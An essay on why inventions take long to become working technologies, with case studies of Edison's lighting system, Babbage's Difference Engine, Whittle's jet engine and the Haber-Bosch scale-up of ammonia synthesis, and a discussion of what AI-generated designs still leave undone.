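# From Scientific Insight to Working Technology: What Holds Inventions Back, and What AI Changes

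## What separates a scientific insight from a working technology

The implementation gap is the time, work and failure between knowing that something should work and having something that works reliably for people who didn't help make it. Economists and historians of technology have argued since the 1940s about what the gap consists of and whether more science narrows it. AI has changed the argument because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and designs for molecules and materials. Somebody still has to find out which designs work, make them in quantity and get people to use them.

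The electric lamp made it from idea to common use. Inventors before Thomas Edison already had lamps in which a current heated a thin filament until it glowed. Some had platinum filaments and cost too much, and others soon burned out, as Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, recounts in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* on his blog, The Roots of Progress. Edison's laboratory tried thousands of materials to find a filament that would last. He wanted one with high electrical resistance because he knew from the physics of circuits that the lamp would then need less power, Crawford explains in *Innovation is not linear* (Works in Progress, 2020). By 1879 Edison had a practical lamp.

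Edison then needed a way to supply his lamp with electricity. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, he built small generating plants at his laboratory in 1879 and aboard the steamship Columbia in 1880. In September 1882 he opened the Pearl Street power station in New York, with six dynamos of 27 tons each, nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper wire and 59 customers. It did not make money at first. Most homes got electricity much later. According to the lecture slides *The System Builders*, 8% of American households had it in 1907 and 34.7% in 1920. At the 1940 census, 61 years after Edison's lamp, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light.

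### The terms, in order

A *scientific insight* is knowledge that an effect exists, or that a design should work, before anyone has a device that uses it. For the lamp, the insight was that a current can make a thin conductor glow. An *invention* is a new device, substance or process that someone has shown to work at least once, such as the short-lived platinum lamps. A *working technology* is an invention that is reliable, cheap and safe enough for regular use outside the place where it was built. Edison's lamp became one sometime between the Columbia and Pearl Street installations. The implementation gap runs from the scientific insight to the working technology.

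*Scale-up* means going from one working specimen to reliably producing many. It usually begins inside the gap and continues long after. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) reports that the cost of light bulbs fell by more than a factor of five as manufacturers learned from making them. *Diffusion* is the spread of a working technology among the people and firms that could use it. Electric light spread over the decades between Pearl Street's 59 customers and the 1940 census.

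Much of the literature uses the word "innovation" for something close to a working technology. The OECD's *Concepts for measuring innovation* (2018), a chapter of the handbook that national statisticians follow, requires an innovation to be in active use or available for others to use, which rules out ideas and prototypes. This standard is lower than the one for a working technology, because a product that goes on sale can meet it even if it disappoints every buyer.

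### When has somebody invented something?

Crawford would not call the early lamps inventions. He considers the phrase "the first practical X" redundant, because inventing a thing means inventing a practical version of it, and anything less is a demo or a prototype. His best example is the computer. The Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays, worked, but the ENIAC of 1945, which used vacuum tubes, was about 600 times faster at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. Crawford credits the ENIAC's builders with inventing the computer because he thinks a large enough difference in speed turns a curiosity into a tool.

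Brian Potter, who writes about the history of construction and technology, counts the first working example as the invention. With help from the AI model Claude, he assessed how much earlier each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that he found most could not have come much earlier.

The choice of rule can move an invention's date by decades. An essay in Asterisk about a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies gives three possible dates for the light-emitting diode: 1927, when the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had a working one; 1962, when Texas Instruments and General Electric reinvented it; and 1968, when Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays. Potter's rule dates the invention to 1927 and treats the next 41 years as a period when nobody could do much with it, while Crawford's rule dates it to 1968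 and treats the same years as the wait for the invention.

Measuring how late an invention arrived requires using the same standard for the date it became feasible and the date it appeared. Potter's study puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, once engines had enough power for their weight, so the Wright brothers' 1903 flight looks about fifteen years late. Kline and Rosenberg call the 1903 machine a "frail and economically worthless novelty". Anyone who prefers a later date for the airplane for that reason also has to move the starting date, because a *practical* airplane became feasible later than a bare hop did. Most of the dispute goes away if "invention" means the first working example and "working technology" means what Crawford calls an invention.

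In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford measures delay only from the point when an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. After that, people still have to get the idea, find money and helpers, and fail for a while, so he does not find a long delay strange in itself. He regards several decades as normal for the 18th and 19th centuries, and the half-century from Faraday's electromagnetism to Edison as unremarkable. One of his readers objected that a model with so many causes of delay can explain any delay. This is a real weakness, and it makes the model more useful for identifying possible causes of delay than for making predictions.

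### The linear model and its critics

The familiar picture of how insight becomes technology is the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then the market. People often trace it to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which the engineer Vannevar Bush argued for public funding of basic research. By the early 1950s, the new US National Science Foundation was justifying its budget with a sequence of stages, each dependent on the one before. Godin (2006), in *The Linear Model of Innovation*, found that nobody had documented the model's precise source and argued that it has survived criticism largely because of statistics.

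The main objection is that technology often comes before the science that explains it. Steam engines were at work in the 18th century, and physicists developed thermodynamics in the 19th partly to explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained how it worked until 1971. Kline and Rosenberg wrote in 1986, a century after the bicycle was invented, that a leading expert on dynamics had recently tried and failed to analyze the stability of a bicycle with a rider. For his lighting system, Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyze the parallel circuit, in which each lamp has its own path to the supply. Electrical engineering has depended on that analysis ever since.

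Kline and Rosenberg instead put design at the center of innovation. Engineers start from what they already know, build something, learn from its failures and its users, and build again. They turn to new research only when existing knowledge runs out, which can happen at any point.

Their other complaint is that most of the work comes after the original idea. Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s, yet few people could name any of the inventions responsible, because the gain came from many small improvements to boilers, alloys and turbines. *The relationship between science and technology* (Brooks, 1994) cites a 1967 estimate of how the effort of introducing a new product divides up. Conception, including research and basic invention, takes 5–10%, while preparing to manufacture, including plant layout, tooling and process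 design, takes 40–60%. The figures are old and describe a typical product that reached the market. Brooks warns that they leave out projects that died at the idea stage, so research must take a larger share of total spending than of spending on any one success. Even so, an AI that supplied only the concept would leave at least 90% of the work on such a product to others.

Criticism of the linear model can go too far, and *In defence of the linear model* (2010) argues that many attacks rest on loose interpretations of it. Science has played a large part in the history of technology. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, but nobody developed a vaccine for another disease for almost ninety years, until researchers knew from germ theory what to look for. About a quarter of US patents in 2018 cited scientific papers directly, according to New Things Under the Sun's *More Science Leads to More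 Innovation*. Harvey Brooks judged that inventors of mechanical devices can often manage with little science, while electrical, chemical and nuclear technology depend on it deeply.

The objection shows that the linear model is wrong about the order of events, but it doesn't refute the claim that science shortens the search. Crawford suggests that inventors can get slightly ahead of scientific explanation by experimenting, and sometimes the explanation follows, but they cannot get very far ahead of what is known.

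### Four clocks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a more recent account of the stages in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer; he counts sixty years of research behind today's large language models. Hype grows much faster: advertisements for "AI agents" were absent from San Francisco's buses in mid-2025 and nearly unavoidable a year later. Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of continuous use at scale.

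His example for hardware is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the Waymo robotaxi. Waymo now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars in the city.

In the terms used for the lamp, Brooks's research clock covers the stretch from insight to a convincing invention, and his deployment clock covers scale-up and diffusion. Hype doesn't correspond to any stage, but Brooks thinks it causes harm when people assume that factories, supply chains and customer support will keep up with the pace of announcements.

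Brooks's numbers are rules of thumb from cases he chose, and the one for software looks shaky. Jon Gertner, in Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?*, observes that new software can reach a huge audience almost instantly, while energy technologies take far longer to spread. Both can be right if Gertner is measuring how quickly people get a program and Brooks is measuring how long companies take to rebuild their routines around it, which may well take the twenty years he estimates. When a reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. That is a reasonable guess from past experience, but it doesn't settle the question, because none of the older technologies in his examples could take over part of the inventing.

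### What a machine-generated invention still lacks

A machine-generated invention is a design, molecule, material, program or proof that comes mainly from an AI system. The term is loose, since some of these are not yet inventions by any definition. The amount of work that remains after the AI finishes is what matters.

For a mathematical proof, almost nothing remains. A proof checker, a program that tests every logical step against fixed rules, can accept or reject it, and people then need only confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. The proof is then finished. (Its uses may not be. A proof that a faster algorithm exists does not guarantee a program that is faster on any problem people actually have.)

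A program is an invention as soon as it works. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so scale-up is quick wherever the computers already exist. It takes longer to find out whether the program still works when real people use it, and whether they will change their habits for it.

An AI's design for a drug or a battery material is a scientific insight, in the sense defined above, until a laboratory has made it. It is a claim, perhaps a very good one, that something should work. Someone still has to synthesize it, test it, learn to produce it and, for a medicine, get permission to sell it. A count that combines a thousand checked proofs with a thousand candidate molecules therefore mixes finished work with things nobody has started to build.

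### Complements and bottlenecks

Two terms from economics help identify what is missing. A *complement* is an input that another input needs to be useful, as a pilot needs a plane. Edison's lamp needed dynamos and wires. The OECD handbook gives the example of electric cars, which need charging stations, and notes that the firms or agencies to build a missing complement may not exist yet. A *bottleneck* is the scarce input that limits the pace, so adding more of the other inputs helps little.

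Synthetic rubber was held back mainly by a lack of demand. Kline and Rosenberg write that chemists had largely completed the basic research before the First World War, but synthetic rubber could not compete with cheap natural rubber. Then the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply, and governments paid to develop the substitute. Better chemists in the 1920s might have lowered its cost somewhat, but chemists already knew it could be made.

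The bottleneck also moves as each problem is solved. Before 1879, the incandescent lamp lacked a durable filament. Once Edison had one, the main obstacle was the supply of electricity, and even after power stations had spread, millions of homes still had no wiring. A much better filament in 1890 would have done little for a family whose street had no power cable.

Forecasts about AI differ widely in part because forecasters assume different bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Rodney Brooks would allow decades even for a self-driving taxi. Cotra's forecast is easier to believe if the main shortage is of good ideas. If factories, trial results or customers are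 scarce instead, more ideas will mostly add to the backlog. AI's effect on a particular technology therefore depends on which input is scarce and whether AI can supply it.

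## Inventions held back by engineering

When a sound idea goes unused for decades, people tend to blame the engineering of the time, which can mean several things. A *missing part* is a part or material that the design needs but nobody can make. A *failure of integration* occurs when people can make every part, but the assembled machine jams or overheats. A *project collapse* occurs when the machine would work, but the money runs out, the builders quarrel or the customer loses interest.

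The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better alloy can make it possible to build a missing part, for example, but it won't resolve a dispute over an unpaid bill. The distinction is also easy to get wrong afterwards, because an unfinished machine looks much the same whatever stopped the work.

### A machine that only adds

The English mathematician Charles Babbage conceived the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in 1821 but never finished it. At the time, navigators, bankers and engineers looked up logarithms and other functions in printed tables. People calculated the numbers by hand, copied them and set them in type, making mistakes at each stage. Doron Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (Scientific American, 1993), cites a contemporary count of 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables picked at random. Some of the corrections had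 errors too. Babbage wanted a machine that would calculate the numbers and press them straight into soft metal for printing, so that nobody had to copy them.

The machine relied on the method of differences, which produces the values of a polynomial (a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as x³ or 2x² + 5) by addition alone. For the cubes of successive whole numbers, subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences, subtracting each first difference from the next gives the second differences, and repeating the step gives third differences that are always 6.

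| x | x³ | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |

We can fill in the next row from right to left using only addition. The third difference stays at 6, so the new second difference is 24 + 6 = 30, the new first difference is 61 + 30 = 91, and the next cube is 125 + 91 = 216, which is 6³. The method works for every polynomial, because if the highest power of x is n, the nth differences are constant. Polynomials can in turn approximate logarithms and many other functions. Since each result builds on the one before, a correct number at the bottom of the table is good evidence that the numbers above it are correct.

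In Babbage's engines, a toothed wheel holds each digit and a column of wheels holds a number. The hard part is carrying, because adding 1 to a number like 999,999 changes every digit. In earlier calculators, the turn of one wheel had to supply the force to move all the others, which limited the machines to six or eight digits, perhaps twelve, as Swade (1999) explained in the Stanford talk *Babbage Difference Engine #2*. Babbage separated the addition from the carrying. A wheel that passes from 9 to 0 sets a small lever. Rotating arms then sweep up the column, and wherever they meet a set lever, they push the next wheel forward by one. The arms move only one wheel at a time, so a column can have 30 digits or more.

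### Twelve thousand parts and an unpaid bill

The British government gave Babbage £1,500 in 1823, and he expected to finish in two or three years. He hired Joseph Clement, a London toolmaker and draftsman, to make the parts. Roberts's *History of Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1* describes a decade of growing plans and late payments. The first design gave results to 12 digits using five orders of difference, and the later ones had 18 digits and seven orders. Clement spent much of his time developing the tools he needed, including a large lathe and a planing machine. In May 1829 he stopped work for about a year because Babbage owed him £2,052. Later the Treasury began auditing every bill, which delayed payment by another two or three months. Clement had about ten workers to pay, so Babbage sometimes advanced him as much as £1,000 of his own money.

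The government had agreed to all this without a budget or a delivery date. It had also put up a fireproof building next to Babbage's house, and Babbage wanted Clement to assemble the engine there. Clement asked for £600 a year to cover the cost of moving, which Babbage considered outrageous. In March 1833 Clement asked for his usual advance on an unpaid bill. Babbage refused to pay him anything more until he dropped the claim, so Clement dismissed his workmen, who never returned to the engine.

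By then Clement had made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts. Swade puts the total cost at £17,470, at a time when the steam locomotive John Bull cost £784. The government could have bought 22 locomotives for the same money. (By Roberts's figures, about £2,190 of it went on the buildings.)

The engine's two main sections were at very different stages, though the number of parts makes the whole look half finished. Babbage's son Henry believed that when the government gave up, another £500 would have completed the calculating section, according to *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019), a history of the engine's surviving fragments. Henry was defending his father's memory, so his figure may be low. Charles Jarvis, who had been Clement's chief draftsman, wrote in 1833 that the workshop had done little of consequence on the printing section, and that it was much more difficult than the calculating section.

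Babbage tried for years to restart the project. The government changed three times between 1833 and 1835, so he had to keep explaining himself to new ministers. He probably weakened his case in December 1834 by telling the Duke of Wellington that he had since invented a completely new and more powerful engine. The government withdrew in 1842, partly on the advice of the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, who called the Difference Engine "worthless".

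The failure to complete Charles Babbage's Difference Engine looks like a project collapse. Swade found no evidence from the time to support the common claim in histories of computing that Victorian workshops were too imprecise. Still, the project might have failed even without the quarrel between Babbage and his engineer, Joseph Clement. In 1832 Clement had assembled a demonstration piece from about 2,000 parts, roughly a seventh of the calculating section, and it still works. He could evidently make the parts and get some of them to run together, but nobody knew whether a complete engine would run.

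### The Science Museum builds one

In 1985 Swade, then the new curator of computing at London's Science Museum, set out with his colleagues to build a full-sized engine. They chose Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849 but never tried to build. Its complete drawings survive, and it needs about a third as many parts as the first engine, so the museum tested a simpler machine than the one Clement left unfinished.

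Two members of the project measured parts that Clement had made for the first engine and found that he could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2.0 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 millimeters). The museum took care not to make its own parts more precisely than that. On November 29, 1991, the 4,000-part calculating section completed its first full calculation, the first 100 values in a table of seventh powers. The section had cost just under £300,000. The museum added the printing section, with another 4,000 parts, in 2002. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision was not what limited Babbage.

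That seems right as far as precision goes. Several things make the rebuild a weaker test of everything else.

The museum's 46 subcontractors used modern machinery, some of it computer-controlled, and made 4,000 parts in six months. Clement took ten years to make nearly three times as many, so the museum's suppliers were about seven times faster. Clement couldn't divide the work among suppliers in the same way, because screw threads had no common standard and even two lathes in the same workshop might cut threads that didn't match. His parts were accurate enough, but they took a lot of skilled labor, and the rebuild doesn't show what a full set would have cost by his methods. Slow production also gave Babbage, Clement and the Treasury more time to quarrel. In that sense, the engineering of the day did contribute to the project's collapse.

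The drawings were also incomplete. They show the shape and purpose of each part but not its material, precision or method of manufacture, as Swade (1996) explains in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 Technical Description*. The museum needed 50 new drawings to add the missing details, with advice from specialists in 19th-century workshop practice. In Babbage's time, Clement and his workers would have supplied much of this from unwritten knowledge.

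The drawings also had mistakes, one of which would have stopped the machine from working. The number wheels turned in the wrong direction, so they could not have set the levers for carrying. Allan Bromley, the Australian researcher who had proposed the rebuild, fixed this by mirror-reversing some parts. Readers of the website that hosts Swade's technical description have debated whether the drawing was wrong. One argued that it makes sense if the addition happens at a different point in the cycle. Tim Robinson, who built a working model, replied that Babbage's timing diagram is based on the alternating arrangement the museum adopted.

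The museum found more faults as the work went on. Outside engineers warned that nobody would be able to turn the handle, so the museum fitted a gear that made it four times easier to turn. The engineers were right, but the cause was one that no one had foreseen, a cam that was too steep. Babbage's procedure for entering the starting numbers could disturb wheels the operator had just set, so the museum had to add locks. The museum's engineers finished assembling the machine in May 1991, but it kept jamming, and they didn't get a full calculation out of it until late November. They couldn't disconnect one section to test another, so they had to work along the machine to find where the parts stopped moving freely.

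Swade had expected machine-made copies of a part to be interchangeable, but the engineers had to adjust parts by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism. *Build*, the technical description's chapter on assembly, calls for two people to check each carry lever and for a special tool to bend any lever that moves too far or not far enough. If the clearance is too small, a steel arm snaps the bronze lever.

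These are failures of integration, and Babbage would have run into them too. Swade argues that Babbage could have solved them as the museum did, since it used only techniques and devices available to him. This is convincing for each fault separately, but it is less clear that Babbage could have kept a project alive through six months of unexplained jams, given how his first one ended. Even the museum's project nearly collapsed. In June 1990 the company that was going to build the engine went bankrupt just before signing the contract. The museum hired the company's two Babbage engineers the next day and mailed the orders for parts minutes before the deadline.

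### The cruder engine that worked

Babbage's standards may have been higher than a difference engine needed. A Swedish printer, Georg Scheutz, and his son Edvard read about Babbage's first engine and built their own, mostly to their own design. It had a wooden frame, and they made it with simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. They finished it in 1843 and demonstrated it successfully to the Swedish Royal Academy. It was smaller and less sophisticated than Babbage's engines, but it cost far less.

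The Scheutzes later built two metal versions, and the second went to the General Register Office in London, which used it to calculate and print tables. William Farr, the office's statistician, complained that it needed "frequent tuning and skilful handling". The machine lacked the devices Babbage had included in his design to stop wheels from slipping out of position. Babbage wanted his engine to jam rather than print a wrong number, and some of the precision and expense of his design served that purpose.

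The rebuild cannot show whether Babbage's engine would have been worth its cost. The Scheutz machine is better evidence, because a government office had one. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, the expected savings never appeared, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt. By the 1870s the arithmometer, a more modest desktop calculator, was starting to displace it. A more reliable engine might have done better, but it would have cost far more. Experts at the time disagreed about whether anyone needed new tables, or results to 30 digits when instruments could measure only a few. People feared that errors in the tables would wreck ships, but Swade looked at a few courts-martial over ships run aground and found none that specifically blamed the tables.

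The 1991 engine proves that Babbage's second design was sound once somebody had corrected the drawings, and that it works with parts no more precise than Clement's. That rules out a lack of precision as the obstacle. It does not prove that Clement would have finished the first engine, or show what finishing it would have cost. It is also weak evidence about the Analytical Engine, a far larger programmable machine that Babbage designed but never built. On The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford argues that nobody could have built Babbage's "computer" with the technology of the day. If he means the Analytical Engine, his claim is consistent with the success of the 1991 engine.

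### Why the jet engine had to wait

Missing parts held back the jet engine. A turbojet takes in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand, first through a turbine and then out of a nozzle at the back. The turbine mainly drives the compressor, and the energy left in the gas when it reaches the nozzle produces the thrust.

Compression in a jet engine takes so much work that modest losses can use up all the energy left for the jet. Suppose, in round numbers, that a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work and that the hot gas can supply 200 units as it expands. A compressor that is 80% efficient needs 125 units (100 ÷ 0.8). If the turbine is also 80% efficient, it has to take about 156 units from the gas to deliver those 125, which leaves 44 for the jet. If the compressor were only 65% efficient, it would need 154 units and the turbine would have to take 192, leaving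 8. If the turbine were also only 65% efficient, it would have to take 237 units, more than the 200 available, so the engine couldn't keep itself turning.

Hotter gas helps because it gives up more energy as it expands. With 250 units available, the engine with the 65% compressor and the 80% turbine would have 58 left for the jet. But hotter gas also heats the turbine blades, which weakens the metal. Alloys that withstand more heat can therefore partly make up for a poor compressor, and vice versa, but for a long time engineers had neither good alloys nor good compressors.

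John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, with a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Meher-Homji, in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, finds no record that anyone built it and doubts that it could have kept itself running, because its piston compressor would have needed too much power.

In 1929, Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, thought of using a gas turbine to produce a propelling jet, and he applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry turned him down on the grounds that no existing material could withstand the conditions inside such an engine, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002). In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, a lecture to mechanical engineers, Whittle (1945) explained why he had disagreed. He thought others were too quick to treat the low efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines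 as inevitable. He also saw that the problem would be easier in an airplane. Air at high altitude is cold, so it takes less work to compress, and the plane's forward speed does part of the compressing efficiently. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion avoids the turbine's losses.

He was still asking for a lot. He assumed a compressor efficiency of 80%, when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. He wanted the compressor to raise the air's pressure about fourfold in a single stage, but he knew of none that had achieved more than two and a half times. He also needed fuel to burn far more intensely in a small space than anyone had achieved. Most of the oil burner makers he asked at a trade fair told him this requirement was far too stringent.

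Whittle also lacked money. The firms he approached in 1930 turned him down, and he later let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee. Little happened until 1935, when two former officers offered to find backers. The company they formed with him in 1936, Power Jets, began with £2,000.

Whittle's first engine ran on April 12, 1937. It sped up out of control several times, in some cases because leaked fuel had pooled unnoticed in the combustion chamber. Over the next four months his team got it to 13,600 revolutions per minute, short of its design speed of 17,750. The compressor performed far below expectations and the fuel burned badly. The combustion chamber also heated some of the air entering the compressor, and hotter air takes more work to compress. Whittle now had the parts he needed to run an engine, but he had not yet integrated them successfully.

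A later version, the W1, powered the Gloster E28/39 airplane in 1941. Most large jet engines now use an axial compressor, which passes air through successive rings of blades. *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* reports that engineers did not solve the axial compressor's worst problems until the early 1950s. It also reports that the highest thrust available has risen more than a hundredfold since the W1 because of better materials and new engine layouts.

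The Air Ministry was wrong about Whittle's engine, but it had reason for its doubts, since poor compressor efficiency was among the main defects of the 1937 engine. Barber was more clearly held back by engineering. No amount of money or good management would have let him build a jet engine in 1791, whereas Babbage might well have finished his Difference Engine with a few more years of both.

### How long do feasible inventions wait?

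Babbage and Whittle are famous partly because their stories are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how long inventions usually wait. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok sorts ideas by their timing. He considers Babbage's Analytical Engine ahead of its time and the telephone, which several people invented independently, of its time. He is most interested in "ideas behind their time", which people could have had much earlier but didn't. His examples from 2010 were experimental economics, randomized clinical trials and view morphing, the film effect better known as "bullet time". He grants that, on closer inspection, such an idea sometimes did have to wait for something else.

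Brian Potter tried to measure this in a 2026 study of 190 inventions. The study relies on Claude's estimates for 166 of them, and compares the earliest date each was feasible, given the technology and knowledge it needed, with the date of its first working example.

Well over half of the inventions appeared within 50 years of becoming feasible, but a long tail of others came much later. Tabarrok considers the stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns, somewhat less so. The lag shrank after 1900. When something held an invention back, it was more often a missing technology than missing scientific knowledge.

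If these results are right, having the idea sooner would not have brought most inventions forward by much. Barber had the idea of the gas turbine well over a century before anyone could make a good enough compressor. But the idea may have been what was missing for inventions in the long tail such as the stethoscope, which can be as simple as a wooden tube. A machine that easily produces good ideas would help most with inventions like these.

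An invention that arrives 45 years after it becomes possible still falls inside the 50-year limit. That delay is longer than most careers, and shortening it by a few decades would be a large gain. Tabarrok finds it reassuring that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they become possible, but whether they do depends on what counts as quick.

The dates are also uncertain. A language model learns from written histories, and historians can repeat a mistake for generations, as they did with Babbage's supposed lack of precision. Potter has published the full prompt and Claude's output for every invention, so anyone can check an entry, but checking one properly takes work. Crawford once described the draisine, a forerunner of the bicycle, as a thing of wood and iron tires, both ancient technologies. Another writer, Nick Szabo, pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball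 bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential. Crawford concluded that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier must first examine every part, material and manufacturing process.

Overlooking a detail like the ball bearings makes the estimated feasible date too early and the estimated delay too long. Hindsight can cause the opposite error, because someone who knows when an invention appeared can usually find a component that arrived shortly before it, and may be too quick to judge that component essential. It is hard to say which error is more common in Claude's estimates.

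The list also includes only successes. It leaves out any idea that has been feasible since, say, 1950 but that nobody has yet turned into an invention, and any project that collapsed and was never revived. This may explain part of the shrinking lag, because in a study from 2026, an invention that became feasible in 1980 can show a delay of at most 46 years, even if others from that year eventually take longer.

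The study also stops counting at the first working example, so it leaves out the wait for a version people can use. By that rule, the difference engine had arrived by 1843 at the latest, when the Scheutzes finished their wooden-framed machine, and the turbojet by April 1937, when Whittle's engine was running out of control in a factory in Rugby. Whittle's design took four more years to power an airplane, and the difference engine never became a working technology.

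## From one working specimen to production in quantity

Even when an invention works and people want it, making it in quantity can take longer than inventing it. A large version of a process holds heat differently from a small one, mixes less evenly and wears out parts that seemed sound in a short trial. An ingredient that a laboratory buys by the gram may not exist in the amounts a factory needs.

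### Ten times wider

The effect of size on heat is the easiest to calculate, for example by comparing a cylindrical vessel 10 centimeters wide and tall with one ten times as wide and tall.

| | Small vessel | Large vessel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and height | 10 cm | 100 cm | × 10 |
| Surface | 471 cm² | 47,100 cm² | × 100 |
| Volume | 0.785 liters | 785 liters | × 1,000 |
| Surface per liter | 600 cm² | 60 cm² | ÷ 10 |

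A vessel ten times as wide as another of the same shape has a hundred times the surface but a thousand times the volume, so each liter has a tenth of the cooling surface. If a reaction gives off the same heat per liter in both, each square centimeter of the large vessel's wall has to pass ten times as much heat. Well-stirred contents that are 3°C hotter than the coolant in the small vessel will be about 30°C hotter in the large one. Without any stirring, heat has to conduct through the contents to reach the wall, and the temperature difference between center and wall grows with the square of the width, from 3°C to 300°C. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter and so give off heat faster, which can end in an explosion.

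Engineers can add cooling pipes, stir harder or run the reaction more slowly. But then they have a different process from the one that worked on the bench, and they have to test it again.

Pressure also makes large vessels expensive to build. The stress in a thin cylindrical wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. A vessel ten times as wide therefore needs a wall ten times as thick to hold the same pressure with the same grade of steel.

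### Ammonia: four years from bench to factory

Farmers at the start of the 20th century got much of their nitrogen fertilizer from Chilean saltpeter, a limited resource. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form. The German chemist Fritz Haber wanted to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction turns four molecules of nitrogen and hydrogen into two of ammonia, so high pressure favors ammonia. It also gives off heat, so high temperature favors the original gases, but at low temperature the reaction is very slow. Haber needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and he found that osmium and uranium worked well.

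Haber took the process to the chemical company BASF in 1908. On July 2, 1909, he and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol delivered a bench apparatus that produced ammonia continuously (Johnson, 2022, *Making Ammonia*). It ran at around 175 atmospheres and 550°C (Flavell-While, *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*). The synthesis had now been invented, and BASF gave Carl Bosch the job of turning it into a factory. His Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), lists three problems that his staff worked on at the same time: obtaining cheap gases, finding a catalyst that would last, and building an apparatus that could hold the reaction.

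Hydrogen was the largest cost. For the first tests BASF had enough from the electrolysis that made its chlorine, but every known method of producing hydrogen in bulk was too expensive or left it too impure. The company settled on water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide that it made from coal. At first it separated the hydrogen by extreme cooling. Later it found a catalyst that made carbon monoxide react with steam to give more hydrogen. About 2% carbon monoxide remained, which had to be removed because it poisons the catalyst used to make ammonia. Bosch's staff washed it out with a copper solution and built an instrument to keep that solution at the right strength.

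Osmium was too scarce for a large factory. Bosch put the world's supply at a few kilograms and Johnson puts it at several dozen. BASF had already bought it, but either amount would have supported only modest production. Uranium was expensive, and oxygen and water ruined it. Alwin Mittasch, who led the catalyst research, had his staff test 50 to 100 materials a week in small high-pressure ovens, about 20,000 tests in all. They found that iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali worked best. Haber had tried pure iron hundreds of times without success, and he wrote to BASF in 1910 that it worked when impure.

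The patent that Bosch cites for mixed catalysts dates from January 1910, six months after the bench demonstration and more than three years before the factory opened. At 100 materials a week, the laboratory could have tested fewer than 3,000 by the patent date, so most of the 20,000 tests must have gone into improving a type of catalyst that BASF already had.

The steel took longer to get right. Haber's apparatus was poorly suited to long experiments, so BASF redesigned it and ran 24 small laboratory converters day and night for years. These gave little trouble because the surrounding air kept their outer walls cool. Bosch's first two production tubes had walls about 30 millimeters thick, and gas flames heated them from outside. He put them in a reinforced concrete chamber far from where people worked, and both burst after 80 hours.

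Bosch suspected nitrogen, which can make iron brittle, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged metal. He had started his career as a metallurgist, so he examined the structure of the steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers of the time rarely did. Carbon steel gets its strength from carbon-rich crystals scattered through the iron. These crystals had vanished from the inside of the burst tubes. Hydrogen had seeped into the wall and combined with the carbon to form methane, and the trapped methane had cracked the metal from within. The damage moved outward until the intact part of the wall was too thin to hold the pressure.

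Bosch's staff looked for a metal that hydrogen would not attack or pass through, and at first found nothing suitable. Bosch then realized that the wall's two jobs, holding the pressure and keeping the gas in, could be done by separate pieces of steel. He fitted a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong jacket and drilled small holes through the jacket. The lining kept nearly all the gas in, and the little hydrogen that seeped through it escaped by the holes before it could build up pressure and attack the jacket. The lining turned brittle, but it carried no load of its own because the gas pressed it against the jacket.

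The first lined converter was built in March 1911. It ran for much longer, but then the jackets began to buckle and crack because the flames outside weakened the steel. After a series of heavy explosions, Bosch moved the heating inside by letting in a little air to burn some of the hydrogen. Heat loss also became less of a problem as the converters grew, as the arithmetic in the table above implies. A small converter lost heat too quickly to stay at working temperature, but beyond a certain size the reaction replaced the heat that escaped, and operators needed a heater only for starting up.

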